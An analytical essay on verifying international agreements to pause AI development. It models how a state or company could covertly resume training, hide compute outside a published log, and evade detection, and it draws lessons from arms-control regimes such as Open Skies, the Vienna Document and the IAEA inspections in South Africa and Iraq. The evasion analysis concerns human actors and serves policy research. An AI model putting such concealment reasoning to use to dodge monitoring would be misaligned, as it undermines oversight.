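Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have both paused AI development, one of them about six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it catches up with the leader in 12 months. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that waits a year before cheating needs only 8.6 months, and one that waits two years needs 5.7. Monitoring that took ten months to detect a breach would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

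In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement. A country that cheats by making a secret advance gets 3.2 if the other side doesn't respond, and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and the race resumes. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 or loses 1.5, so a 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make it a losing choice on average. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent over the first 12 months would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for in the example. The payoffs are illustrative, but they show that monitoring that would deter a rational country may be far too little to protect against a reckless one.

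The result also depends on Gan's assumption that overtaking the leader is decisive. If the decisive step were instead being first to build AI better than the best human experts, the follower's cheating would fail in the same example. Once the follower was ahead, it would have nobody to copy, and the leader would still reach that level first after the pause ended.

A small secret project might need much longer. Astral Codex Ten reports that, by the AI Futures Project's calculation, a state hiding 1.5 per cent of its computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Over ten years, even a 1 per cent monthly chance of discovery adds up to a 70 per cent chance of being discovered. The amount a state could hide is very uncertain, though. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of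 the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state would break an agreement on superintelligence only if it believed another state was doing so, and that verification therefore doesn't have to be perfect. This is the game of mutual fear, where a state gains nothing by cheating if its rival complies. If both governments see the situation this way, a modest chance of discovering cheating could be enough. But each would still need some reason to believe that the other sees it this way and would continue to after a change of leadership.

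### What publishing does to the chance of discovery

Publishing the log makes discovery more likely when forbidden work leaves traces in it, because a cheat can't predict what thousands of readers will look for. Publishing it immediately also makes discovery faster. A developer that reported quarterly would publish only once in the first four months of a six-month run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that monitoring public research might work against rule-breakers who aren't trying to hide.

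Anyone trying to hide work can do it outside the log, and would sensibly do so if the monthly chance of discovery were 30 per cent inside the log and 5 per cent outside it. Publishing still helps if working outside the log is slower. With a third as many chips, the six-month run would take 18 months, and at 5 per cent a month the chance of discovery would rise from 26 to 60 per cent.

That benefit depends on the log covering nearly all the chips, which publication can't ensure. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that tracing would fail to account for roughly a million of the 20.2 million chips produced. It considers a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s difficult but not impossible to conceal.

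Published methods could also shorten the hidden run. If they halved the computation it needed, it would take nine months instead of 18, and the chance of discovery would fall from 60 to 37 per cent. Whether publishing deters this cheating therefore depends on how much it slows the hidden work by forcing it to be done outside the log, compared with how much the published methods speed it up.

### Employees as a source of discovery

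A secret project needs people, and any of them might talk. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that the risk of leaks and whistleblowing grows with the importance of a development and the number of people who know about it. If each person who knew had a one in 1,000 chance of reporting the project in any month, a project known to 50 people would have about a 5 per cent chance of being discovered each month, and one known to 350 would have about a 30 per cent chance.

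These figures would fall as AI systems took over more of the research. A project with ten people would have a monthly risk of about 1 per cent, or 6 per cent over six months. The calculation also assumes people act independently, but members of a hand-picked team may share the same loyalties and fear the same punishment.

A public record of runs could make each employee more likely to report a secret one. Without a record, an employee who worries about a secret run has to persuade outsiders that it exists, perhaps by taking confidential documents. If there is a record, she can point out that a run she worked on is missing from it. She also knows that the company has made a false public statement, which may trouble her more than ordinary secrecy would. And if most of the company's methods are already public, she can explain what she saw without giving away many trade secrets.

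She still needs somewhere safe to take the information. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes secure and anonymous channels, and suggests the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme as a model for paying informants. The programme gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties the regulator collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI version could offer similar sums, but large rewards might attract false reports. A published record would help investigators screen these, since they could quickly dismiss a claim that a run was missing from the log if it was there.

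### Whether openness makes racing less worthwhile

The AI Futures Project argues that openness also reduces the gain from racing, because a company that paid for a discovery would share the benefit with all its competitors. Its example is models that reason in a form humans can't read, which might be more capable but would be harder to supervise. At present a company may feel it has to develop them in case a competitor does. Under total research transparency, it could see that nobody else was seriously trying, and it would have little to gain from going first.

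This argument is a good one for companies whose work is all in the log. The log weakens both reasons for racing, since each company can see that the others are holding back and none can keep a new method to itself. But companies could still compete for chips, customers and the datasets that would remain secret. Cotra notes in *total research transparency would be nice* that computing power makes up another large part of the American lead over China, and publishing methods wouldn't give that away.

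Open publication can also speed up the whole field. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their products on it. A restraint agreement would have to limit how developers used new methods. Otherwise, sharing them might bring dangerous systems closer, even though it would make each discovery less profitable.

The argument is weakest against a party that cheats, because a cheat can read everyone else's work without publishing all of its own. Imagine two countries that each discover ten useful methods a year. If both keep them secret, each has ten. If one publishes all ten and the other publishes seven, the honest country has 17 and the cheat has 20. Both have more than they would under mutual secrecy, but the cheat now has a lead of three. The honest country also gives up more if it was already ahead, because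 its methods are worth more to its rival.

Gan's model gives some idea of how much published methods could help a follower that cheats. In the main example, the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Gan also gives a simpler formula, which assumes that the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed. With a six-month lead, doubling the rate at which knowledge spreads would cut the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight. The leader would then have about four months less to discover the breach and respond.

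*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging an agreement's stability by how much breaking it first would improve a party's chance of winning the race. On this test, openness does better when the agreement allows open projects to keep advancing. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo expects that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with open ones. If the agreement halts all development, the frontier stays fixed and each published method brings a covert project closer to it.

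### Why arms control is rare

States have often refused to show their rivals enough to prove compliance, even when an agreement would have saved both sides a lot of money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could remove that fear by letting the other side look wherever it liked. They think the main obstacle is the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that proves compliance also exposes a state to attack.

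In their model, one state might build weapons and another monitors it. A deal is possible only if the monitoring state has a high enough chance of detecting a breach to deter one, but does not learn so much that it would rather attack, or build weapons of its own, than keep the deal. For example, if deterrence requires a 60 per cent chance of detection, but the monitored state can safely allow only enough access for a 40 per cent chance, no deal is possible. If access posed no danger, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

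The severity of this trade-off depends on what other secrets are "colocated" with the thing under inspection. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because spies could easily see ships that took years to build. They couldn't agree on limits on land and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain feared that inspections would expose its depleted stocks, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1990s, inspectors in Iraq needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that organised his personal security, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him.

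The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In the later round it proposed access to only one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both governments came to see the risk as mild.

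Coe and Vaynman's three cases are good evidence that the trade-off has blocked agreements in very different circumstances, but weaker evidence of how often it does so. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Gan's model omits the security risk of monitoring, so a real agreement could fail sooner than the model predicts.

### Whether the same danger applies to AI research records

Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of openness, and warn that a rival may infer more from them than the state meant to disclose. Records of AI training could reveal how far ahead a country is, what its armed forces might soon be able to do, and where its data centres are vulnerable. A country that was behind might fear looking weak, as Britain did, while one that was far ahead might fear that its rival would panic and attack.

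The danger could be fairly mild if the agreement limits training compute but much more severe if it bans certain kinds of research, because only the ban requires readers to see a developer's methods. AI is a harder case than missiles in this respect because a rival that reads working code can run it, whereas an inspector who watches a missile leave a factory doesn't acquire the missile.

Publication also exposes information more widely than inspection, because inspectors can agree to keep what they see confidential, while any government or criminal group can read a public log. Coe and Vaynman suggest that states could ease the trade-off by giving access to a trusted third party that reports only whether they are complying. Like the sensor in the INF negotiations, this works by revealing less, whereas publishing by default reveals as much as possible.

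But some features of AI should make openness easier. Private companies own many of the relevant data centres, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites with few military secrets nearby. Harack and colleagues call the trade-off "the central political challenge" for some of the agreements they examine, and they recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

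Mutual openness might not cancel out the risks. During the Cold War, the United States favoured inspections more than the Soviet Union did because it believed its open society put it at a disadvantage, letting the Soviet Union learn about it without inspections. If American AI companies published everything while Chinese military projects stayed secret, the United States would again be the side asking for access.

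### Companies that cheat and governments that cheat

A company that breaks the rules without its government's knowledge risks fines, the loss of its licence and perhaps prison for its managers. Its government can search its offices, question its staff and reward informants. Competitors who read its published record have a commercial reason to report anything suspicious. In this case openness could raise the chance of discovery considerably. A foreign government would mainly need to know that the company's own government was honestly trying to enforce the rules.

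If the government is cheating with the company's help, most of these safeguards fail. The company has little to fear from regulators who want the project to succeed, and its public record helps to conceal the work. If outsiders discover the work, the government can claim that the company acted alone. If that claim halved the government's loss from being caught, cheating would be worthwhile for half the gain. MIRI's draft agreement weakens this excuse by making each state responsible for every organisation in its jurisdiction.

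Whistleblowing also becomes much more dangerous. An employee who reports a company to her own government may be protected by law, but if she reports a secret state project to a foreign power, her government may treat her as a spy. A reward scheme like the American one wouldn't help, because it depends on a government that wants to punish the company. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that inspection bodies would probably have to be international, to avoid both lax self-policing and overreach by foreign authorities. For example, an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches.

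Insiders sometimes expose governments anyway. Coe and Vaynman note that the world learned about hidden parts of Iraq's weapons programmes only after a family dispute led Saddam's son-in-law to defect. A rival government couldn't count on a similar defection within a six-month window, so it would want a way to check for itself.

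## What the Open Skies Treaty achieved

For almost two decades, the Open Skies Treaty let the United States and Russia fly over and photograph each other's military bases. It gave this right to 34 countries across Europe and North America. The treaty set no limit on weapons or troops, so it was a confidence-building measure, which is an exchange of information or access meant to reduce suspicion without necessarily proving compliance with a limit.

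### From Eisenhower's offer to a treaty

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower first proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete plans of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The flights would have helped to show whether the plans were accurate. The Soviet Union refused. According to the Congressional Research Service, it considered overflights equal to espionage and believed the United States had more to gain. It was probably right about who had more to gain, because neither side had satellites yet and American society was already much more open.

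President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989 and extended it to all members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. He presented it as a test of whether the Soviet Union was committed to real change, as Bell and Wier recount in *Open Skies Treaty* (2019). Soviet negotiators wanted to keep some areas closed for security reasons. The Americans insisted that flights be allowed anywhere and that governments be free to use the pictures for any purpose, according to Jones's *Making a Better Treaty on Open Skies* (2021). The Soviet Union broke up during the talks, and Russia, the United States and 22 other countries signed the treaty on 24 March 1992.

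The treaty did not come into force until 1 January 2002, because Russia, Belarus and Ukraine were slow to ratify it. In the meantime, governments carried out nearly 400 test flights, which Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues describe in *Open Skies* (2004). In *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, Sokov (2021) argues that these flights helped show Moscow that the treaty was useful, especially as Russia had fewer and fewer surveillance satellites. This offers some encouragement to people who want AI companies to begin with voluntary openness, although the test flights closely followed rules that the governments had already negotiated.

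### How a flight worked

Each country had to accept a yearly quota of flights, which was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and two for Portugal, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. Any two countries could fly over each other the same number of times.

The rules for each flight are in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002):

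1. The observing country gave at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrived, without having to reveal the route.
2. After arriving, the team submitted its route at least 24 hours before the flight.
3. The host had four hours to accept the route or propose changes, but no change could put any part of the country out of view.
4. The team had to finish within 96 hours of arriving.

A host country had at least four days' warning of a flight, but could have as little as one day's warning of its route. That was enough time to suspend a sensitive exercise or move tanks under cover, but not to hide an airfield.

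The cameras could not separate objects less than 30 centimetres apart. Their images were sharp enough to distinguish a tank from a truck but not to provide detailed technical intelligence, which eased the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Any member could help certify an aircraft's sensors before their first use. Officials from the observed country flew on board, usually with one at each sensor control station, and that country could insist on supplying the aircraft.

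The host received a copy of the images, and every other member could buy one. Members carried out more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2019. Bell and Wier count more than 500 flights by the United States and its allies over Russia by early 2019, or about one every 12 days. Russia used its rights too, and in August 2017 one of its aircraft flew low over Washington, taking photographs near the White House and the Pentagon. Bell and Wier add that no member ever tried to use prohibited technology on a flight. Cheating would have been unlikely to succeed, because inspectors nearly took each aircraft apart beforehand.

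### Who chose where to look

The observing team chose the route, and the treaty obliged the host to accept it. Open Skies therefore provided agreed access, not voluntary publication. If Russia had published by default instead, it would have photographed its own bases and released the pictures. Its neighbours would have learned little about any base it left out, even from thousands of accurate pictures.

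Suppose a country has 200 military sites and is breaking a promise at one of them. Foreign teams that photograph 20 randomly chosen sites each year have a 10 per cent chance of photographing that site in the first year, and a 41 per cent chance of doing so within five years. If the country chooses which sites to show, it can publish pictures of the other 199 and never show that one. Being able to choose the sites helps observers even more when they have other information, since they could send the next flight to a site named by an informant.

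Because the treaty was binding, members also had grounds to complain when a host refused a flight. They could do so in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, where all members had a seat. A foreign government has no such grounds when an AI company withholds information, because the company's disclosure is voluntary.

A published training log can describe what happened inside a building, which is one clear advantage of publication over aerial photography. Because photographs can't show this, an AI agreement modelled on Open Skies would need a different kind of access. For example, each country might have the right to name a data centre at short notice and take agreed measurements of what its chips were doing.

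### Disputes over restricted areas

The best-known dispute concerned Kaliningrad, a small Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In April 2014 a Polish team flew 1,500 kilometres back and forth across it. Russia said the flight had disrupted civilian air traffic and limited later flights there to 500 kilometres. The United States objected that the treaty contained no such limit, and responded by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii and Alaska. Russia replied that Kaliningrad could still be covered more densely under its limit than Alaska could under the American ones. In February 2020 Russia let the United States, Estonia and Lithuania make a flight somewhat longer than its limit, which Sokov takes as a sign that it was willing to compromise.

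Russia's safety concern may have been genuine, and 500 kilometres is a long flight over such a small area. But Russia had, on its own, changed the terms of access to a region its neighbours particularly wanted to observe.

Another dispute arose from a rule against flying within 10 kilometres of the border of a country outside the treaty. Russia recognises Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, as independent countries, so it applied the rule to its borders with them. Most other members consider them part of Georgia, which belongs to the treaty. Georgia responded by refusing Russian flights. For several years members avoided a confrontation by setting quotas that gave Russia no flights over Georgia. When this failed in 2017, Georgia blocked the whole schedule for 2018, which needed every member's consent, so there were no regular flights that year.

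Countries could also block flights when observation mattered most. In April 2014, soon after annexing Crimea, Russia cancelled an American flight to limit observation of its forces near Ukraine, according to NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*. Other flights went ahead, and FIIA's *Turbulence in arms control* counts 22 over Russia during the first phase of the war in Ukraine. These flights gave governments evidence of Russian military activity that they could share openly, but it did not end the war.

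### Why both powers left

American critics worried about what Russia was learning from its flights. In 2016 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that Russia was collecting "incredible foundational intelligence" on American bases, ports and infrastructure. When Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the US withdrawal in May 2020, he cited Russia's restrictions on flights and accused it of having "weaponized" the treaty by using images from its own flights to help plan attacks on infrastructure.

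Jones finds this second charge odd, because the United States had insisted that members could use the images for any purpose. Sokov points out that the Soviet Union had rejected Eisenhower's offer for much the same reason. The danger could still have been real, since a photograph of a port can reassure one official and help another choose a target. But the Trump administration was also leaving other international agreements, and Jones thinks its real objection was to multilateral cooperation in general.

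The US withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020. Russia then feared that American allies would keep photographing its territory and pass the images to Washington, while the United States no longer had to accept Russian flights. According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Russia demanded legally binding assurances against this and confirmation that it could still fly over American bases in Europe. Sixteen European members rejected its deadline of 1 January 2021 but offered to continue discussions in the commission. The Biden administration decided in May 2021 not to rejoin, and Russia left on 18 December.

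Open Skies images were meant only for members, so Russia could at least ask for a promise that they would not be shared outside the treaty's membership. Nobody could make such a promise about a public log of AI training.

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) reports in *Open Skies Consultative Commission* that the treaty remains in force for 32 countries and that its commission still meets monthly. But almost a third of all flights used to go over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members don't fly over one another. Belarus is still a member but has no observation aircraft. A Belarusian diplomat told a review conference in October 2025 that Germany and Romania had refused to discuss leasing his country one, according to BelTA's *MFA* (2025). He also said the two withdrawals had reduced the area the treaty covers by 80 per cent, though the reduction in land area is nearer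 60 per cent. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) expected that without Russia the remaining flights would be little more than symbolic.

### Whether satellites had made the flights unnecessary

Even before the treaty came into force, American officials knew that their satellites could usually see more than the cameras it allowed. In 2014 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended delaying an upgrade of the American observation aircraft because satellite images were so easy to obtain.

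This argument became stronger as commercial satellites improved. In 2004, Dunay and colleagues wrote that the best ones had a resolution of 60 centimetres, half as sharp as the treaty allowed. By 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service, commercial satellites offered sharper images than the new Russian cameras. Dunay and colleagues also expected the aircraft's infrared sensors to outperform satellites, but treaty members were still not using them in 2021.

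Aircraft did have some practical advantages over satellites. They could fly below the clouds and take routes that no satellite's orbit would follow. The host country knew at least four days ahead that a flight was coming, though not its route. Bell and Wier therefore overstate another advantage when they write that a country had only 24 hours' notice of a flight, compared with three or four days for a satellite pass.

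The Open Skies Treaty gave aerial images to countries that had no reconnaissance satellites of their own, which was most of its members. In Brookings' *A farewell to the Open Skies Treaty*, an American negotiator recalls that the US delegation knew it could already get the information by other means, but understood the treaty's value to other countries. The treaty's images were also more useful to the United States in diplomacy, because releasing its own satellite pictures might reveal what its satellites could do. Russia could dismiss an American satellite picture as a fabrication more easily than a picture from a camera it had helped to certify, taken on a flight with its own officials on board.

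So the flights gave the United States little new information, but they did inform most of its allies, and they produced evidence that everyone could accept. Critics could therefore say both that the United States gained little from the treaty and that Russia gained too much. The United States had flown over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia had flown over it, but Russia had weaker satellites and so had more to learn from each flight.

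Satellites can't replace access to data centres in the same way, but the advantage of shared evidence could still apply to AI. A government would find it harder to dispute measurements its own officials had helped take than a rival's intelligence or a foreign company's account of itself.

### Exchanges of military information in Europe

European governments also tried combining written declarations with inspections. Thirty-five states agreed in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days in advance. Inviting foreign observers was voluntary, and no state had a right to inspect. At Stockholm in 1986, the same states lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days, and gained the right to inspect one another's military activities on the ground. Each state had to accept up to three inspections a year.

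The Vienna Document of 1990 added a yearly exchange of information about troops, major weapons, deployment plans and budgets. Foreign officers could visit military units to check the figures, or inspect a chosen area for unannounced activities. The visits mainly tested whether the declarations were correct, while the area inspections could also reveal omissions. The OSCE notes that some sensitive areas were exempt. The Vienna Document is politically binding, unlike the Open Skies Treaty, which is legally binding.

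The system gave little protection against a government that had decided to stop cooperating. Rosa Hernández (2023) reports in *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* that in 2021 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia about the forces gathering near the Ukrainian border. Russia refused to answer, though it did accept a Swiss inspection in two border regions. In early 2022 it announced that it would host no more inspections, citing the pandemic, and then began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

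The refusal was a less obvious warning at the time than it seems in hindsight, because many other countries had also stopped hosting inspections since 2020 and given the same reason, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*.

In January 2023 Russia also refused to supply its yearly data. It said the information would reach Ukraine and the Czech Republic, which it accused of breaking their own commitments to share information. This resembled its complaint about Open Skies. Its defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, had already argued that without trust "the verification mechanism actually becomes a source of intelligence information".

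Most other members still exchange data and carry out inspections. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) describes Russia's withdrawal from the arrangements as permanent and says that Russia has blocked any update to the document since 2016. Some governments would like the OSCE to help verify a future arms-control agreement. On 6 December 2026 the head of Russia's delegation to the Vienna arms-control talks questioned whether the organisation should be involved, according to Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026).

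## Declarations nobody checked, and records that later helped inspectors

The Vienna Document backed its yearly declarations with visits by foreign officers. Governments have also made declarations that nobody had a right to inspect, and inspectors have sometimes arrived years late and had to rely on surviving paperwork. The results varied widely across six cases.

| Case | What the party disclosed | Who could check it |
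|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons forms, from 1987 | Yearly details of laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants | Nobody, beyond reading the forms |
| American and Soviet nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Public pledges to withdraw whole classes of weapon | Each side's intelligence services |
| Plutonium reports, from 1997 | Yearly totals of civilian plutonium | IAEA inspectors, but fully only in countries without nuclear weapons |
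| South Africa, 1991–93 | An inventory of uranium, then about 15 years of plant records | IAEA inspectors, at every site they asked to see |
| Iraq, from 1991 | Repeated declarations, with few records of what it had destroyed | UN inspectors, with wide powers and an obstructive host |
| Soviet test site, 1986 | Vibrations in the ground | American seismologists with their own instruments |

### Yearly forms on biology

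The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have (United Nations, 2025). The convention has no inspectors, but in 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly forms about their biological activities as a confidence-building measure.

In most years before 2020, fewer than half of the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) submitted a confidence-building form. *BWC Confidence Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also notes doubts about whether the forms are complete and accurate, and reports that they receive little analysis. The public can read a form only if the country that wrote it agrees, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions*. Because so many members don't submit forms, outsiders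 can't infer much when a particular country doesn't.

The Soviet Union submitted forms from the first year while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme had tens of thousands of staff, and much of it was hidden inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The forms gave other governments no way to look for it. Western governments learned its scale mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. South Africa, another member, also developed biological weapons during the 1980s.

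Members have found it hard to improve the system. An official told a United Nations meeting in August 2025 that the forms had not changed since 2011, although members had repeatedly discussed participation. That December, a working group on strengthening the convention ended its session without adopting a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

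On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons meant for the battlefield. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps for the Soviet Union. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* (2017) attributes Bush's decision partly to worry that the Kremlin could lose control of its arsenal.

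Corin describes the pledges as politically binding and non-verifiable (*Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*). They still produced results quickly. Bush reported that the planned American withdrawals were complete (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1992). Klotz, Koch and Miller credit the pledges with taking thousands of weapons on both sides out of service (*Unfinished Business*, 2011). By comparison, the two countries had needed nine years to negotiate START, their 1991 treaty on long-range weapons.

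Neither side needed much proof, because each had its own reasons to act. American nuclear artillery in Europe lost most of its purpose once the Warsaw Pact dissolved. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, Sokov and Potter judge that saving money mattered even more to Moscow than to Washington. Either side would have gained little by cheating, and the other could have tolerated it, since both kept thousands of long-range warheads.

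Sokov and Potter describe the choice between parallel pledges and a treaty as a trade-off between speed and durability. Gorbachev had also proposed talks on a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons, but the United States wasn't ready to negotiate one and the Soviet Union soon collapsed. The two sides never exchanged figures, so they had no agreed starting count for measuring the reductions. American officials later said that Russia had not kept all its pledges, and outsiders had no way to determine whether this was true. More than 20 years after the pledges, von Hippel (2013) could only estimate Russia's stored tactical warheads at about 2,000.

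The missing count also weakened the case for verifying later reductions. Congress asked the US Department of Energy to study how inspectors might confirm that warheads had been dismantled. The department questioned whether such checks were worth doing when nobody knew how many warheads the Soviet Union had, according to von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*. Inspectors could partly remedy this by measuring trace elements in the graphite of old reactors. Neutrons change these elements while a reactor runs, so the measurements give an estimate of how much plutonium it made in total. The method has proved accurate in tests, but no arms-control agreement uses it yet.

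Unverified pledges may still be a useful start. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that unilateral steps are quick and flexible and can help rebuild habits of cooperation when governments distrust one another.

### China's plutonium reports

Nine countries follow voluntary guidelines under which each reports its civilian plutonium to the IAEA every year. Plutonium separated from used reactor fuel can go into new fuel or into bombs. The IAEA publishes the reports, and its *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1998) includes one of the earliest, a letter Japan sent in December 1997.

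A voluntary declaration is more useful when it comes from a country whose figures inspectors can check fully. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the IAEA compares states' reports with its own inspections and with other sources, such as news reports and scientific papers. Japan has promised not to make nuclear weapons and must accept inspections of all its nuclear material, so inspectors can compare its voluntary figures with their own. China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and doesn't have to accept such full inspections.

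China declared that it held 13.8 kilograms of separated civilian plutonium at the end of 2012, the same as in the two previous years, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *China's 2012 civilian plutonium declaration* (2013). The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so this was a small stock. The figure left out military plutonium, which the reporting guidelines don't cover.

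The IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017) records that China sent its plutonium report for the end of 2016 in September 2017. China then stopped reporting. Outsiders could easily miss this at first, because reports sometimes arrive up to a year late, according to Al Jazeera's *Concerns grow over China nuclear reactors shrouded in mystery*. If the next report was due in September 2018, outsiders could not have been confident that China had stopped until about September 2019.

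The reports ended just as they were becoming more important. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, China had recently begun to expand its capacity to produce plutonium. The foundation calculates that, political risks aside, civilian plants could supply enough plutonium for about 100 warheads a year in the 2020s and 200 a year from the 2030s. This is an estimate of capacity, and doesn't show that China has used the plants for weapons.

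Regular reporting made China's silence noticeable, which is one benefit supporters of publishing by default hope for. But China had broken no binding promise, and other governments had no right to demand the missing figures or visit the plants. They couldn't tell whether China was hiding a military use, protecting commercial secrets or merely losing interest in the guidelines.

### What South Africa's old paperwork made possible

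South Africa had secretly built six nuclear devices, and the uranium core and some other parts of a seventh, when its government stopped the programme in November 1989. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the devices dismantled in February 1990. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and by September technicians had melted down the last of the devices' uranium and returned it to the civilian atomic energy corporation. In October, the country sent the IAEA its first inventory of nuclear material. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* points out that the inventory didn't mention the weapons programme.

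The IAEA's member states asked it to verify that the inventory was complete. Its first report, *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), found no evidence that anything was missing. The inspectors had visited every site they asked to see, including Vastrap, a military target range in the Kalahari Desert. There they saw a metal building with a large concrete ramp. Their hosts said the air force used the building for storage and as a workshop. The inspectors took samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. Nobody had tested a device at Vastrap, but the site had two deep shafts that South Africa had prepared for that purpose in the 1970s. De Klerk revealed the programme on 24 March 1993, six months after the report.

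Good access and many records had therefore failed to reveal a programme that the government was still hiding. They were much more useful for establishing how much bomb material South Africa had made. The inspectors began with a simple balance. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a small amount of enriched uranium, which contains more of the isotope uranium-235, and a large amount of depleted uranium, which contains less. The plant doesn't create or destroy uranium-235, so:

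uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

If a plant's records account for less uranium-235 than went in, some enriched uranium may be missing from the inventory. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies at both of South Africa's enrichment plants. The likely cause was poor measurement of the depleted uranium, which the managers hadn't checked carefully because it was worth so little. If the records for 100 tonnes of depleted uranium misstate the share of uranium-235 by 0.05 percentage points, the balance will be wrong by 50 kilograms. The IAEA treats half that amount, in highly enriched uranium, as enough for one bomb. AI developers might make a similar mistake by carefully logging expensive training runs but not idle chips, although an outsider would need both figures to rule out a hidden run.

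The inspectors then used the plant's operating records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium it could have made. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. They showed when each part of the plant had been running and, from 1980, how much electricity it had used. Technical reports described chemical losses peculiar to the plant's process. After examining thousands of these documents, the inspectors judged that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). Compute accounting applies much the same reasoning to training runs.

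The inspectors could also match the accounts of the atomic energy corporation, which had made the enriched uranium, against those of the state arms company, which had put it into weapons. They compared the logbooks for each device with the lists of dismantled parts, and checked both against identification numbers on the parts that remained.

Neither organisation had kept accounts of the natural and depleted uranium used in the weapons programme, or of how the first device was taken apart. The government had also destroyed most of the classified documents by the day before de Klerk's announcement. The IAEA filled some of these gaps by carrying out more than 150 inspections, sampling uranium and interviewing staff. Even so, the Belfer Center notes that only in its statement for 2010 did the IAEA first include South Africa among the countries where it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear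 material or activities.

### What Iraq could not prove

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and to destroy the banned items under international supervision. Iraq declared some of these and hid others. In June 1991, IAEA inspectors photographed undeclared nuclear equipment. According to the Iraq Inquiry, which investigated Britain's part in the later war, Iraq then decided to secretly destroy some of its hidden weapons and equipment in a way that would prevent anyone from establishing exactly what it had destroyed.

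In March 1992, after inspectors said they had evidence that Iraq had kept weapons back, Iraq admitted hiding 85 missiles, more than 130 warheads and eight launchers. It said it had then destroyed them and had kept no written or visual records because it hadn't expected to need proof.

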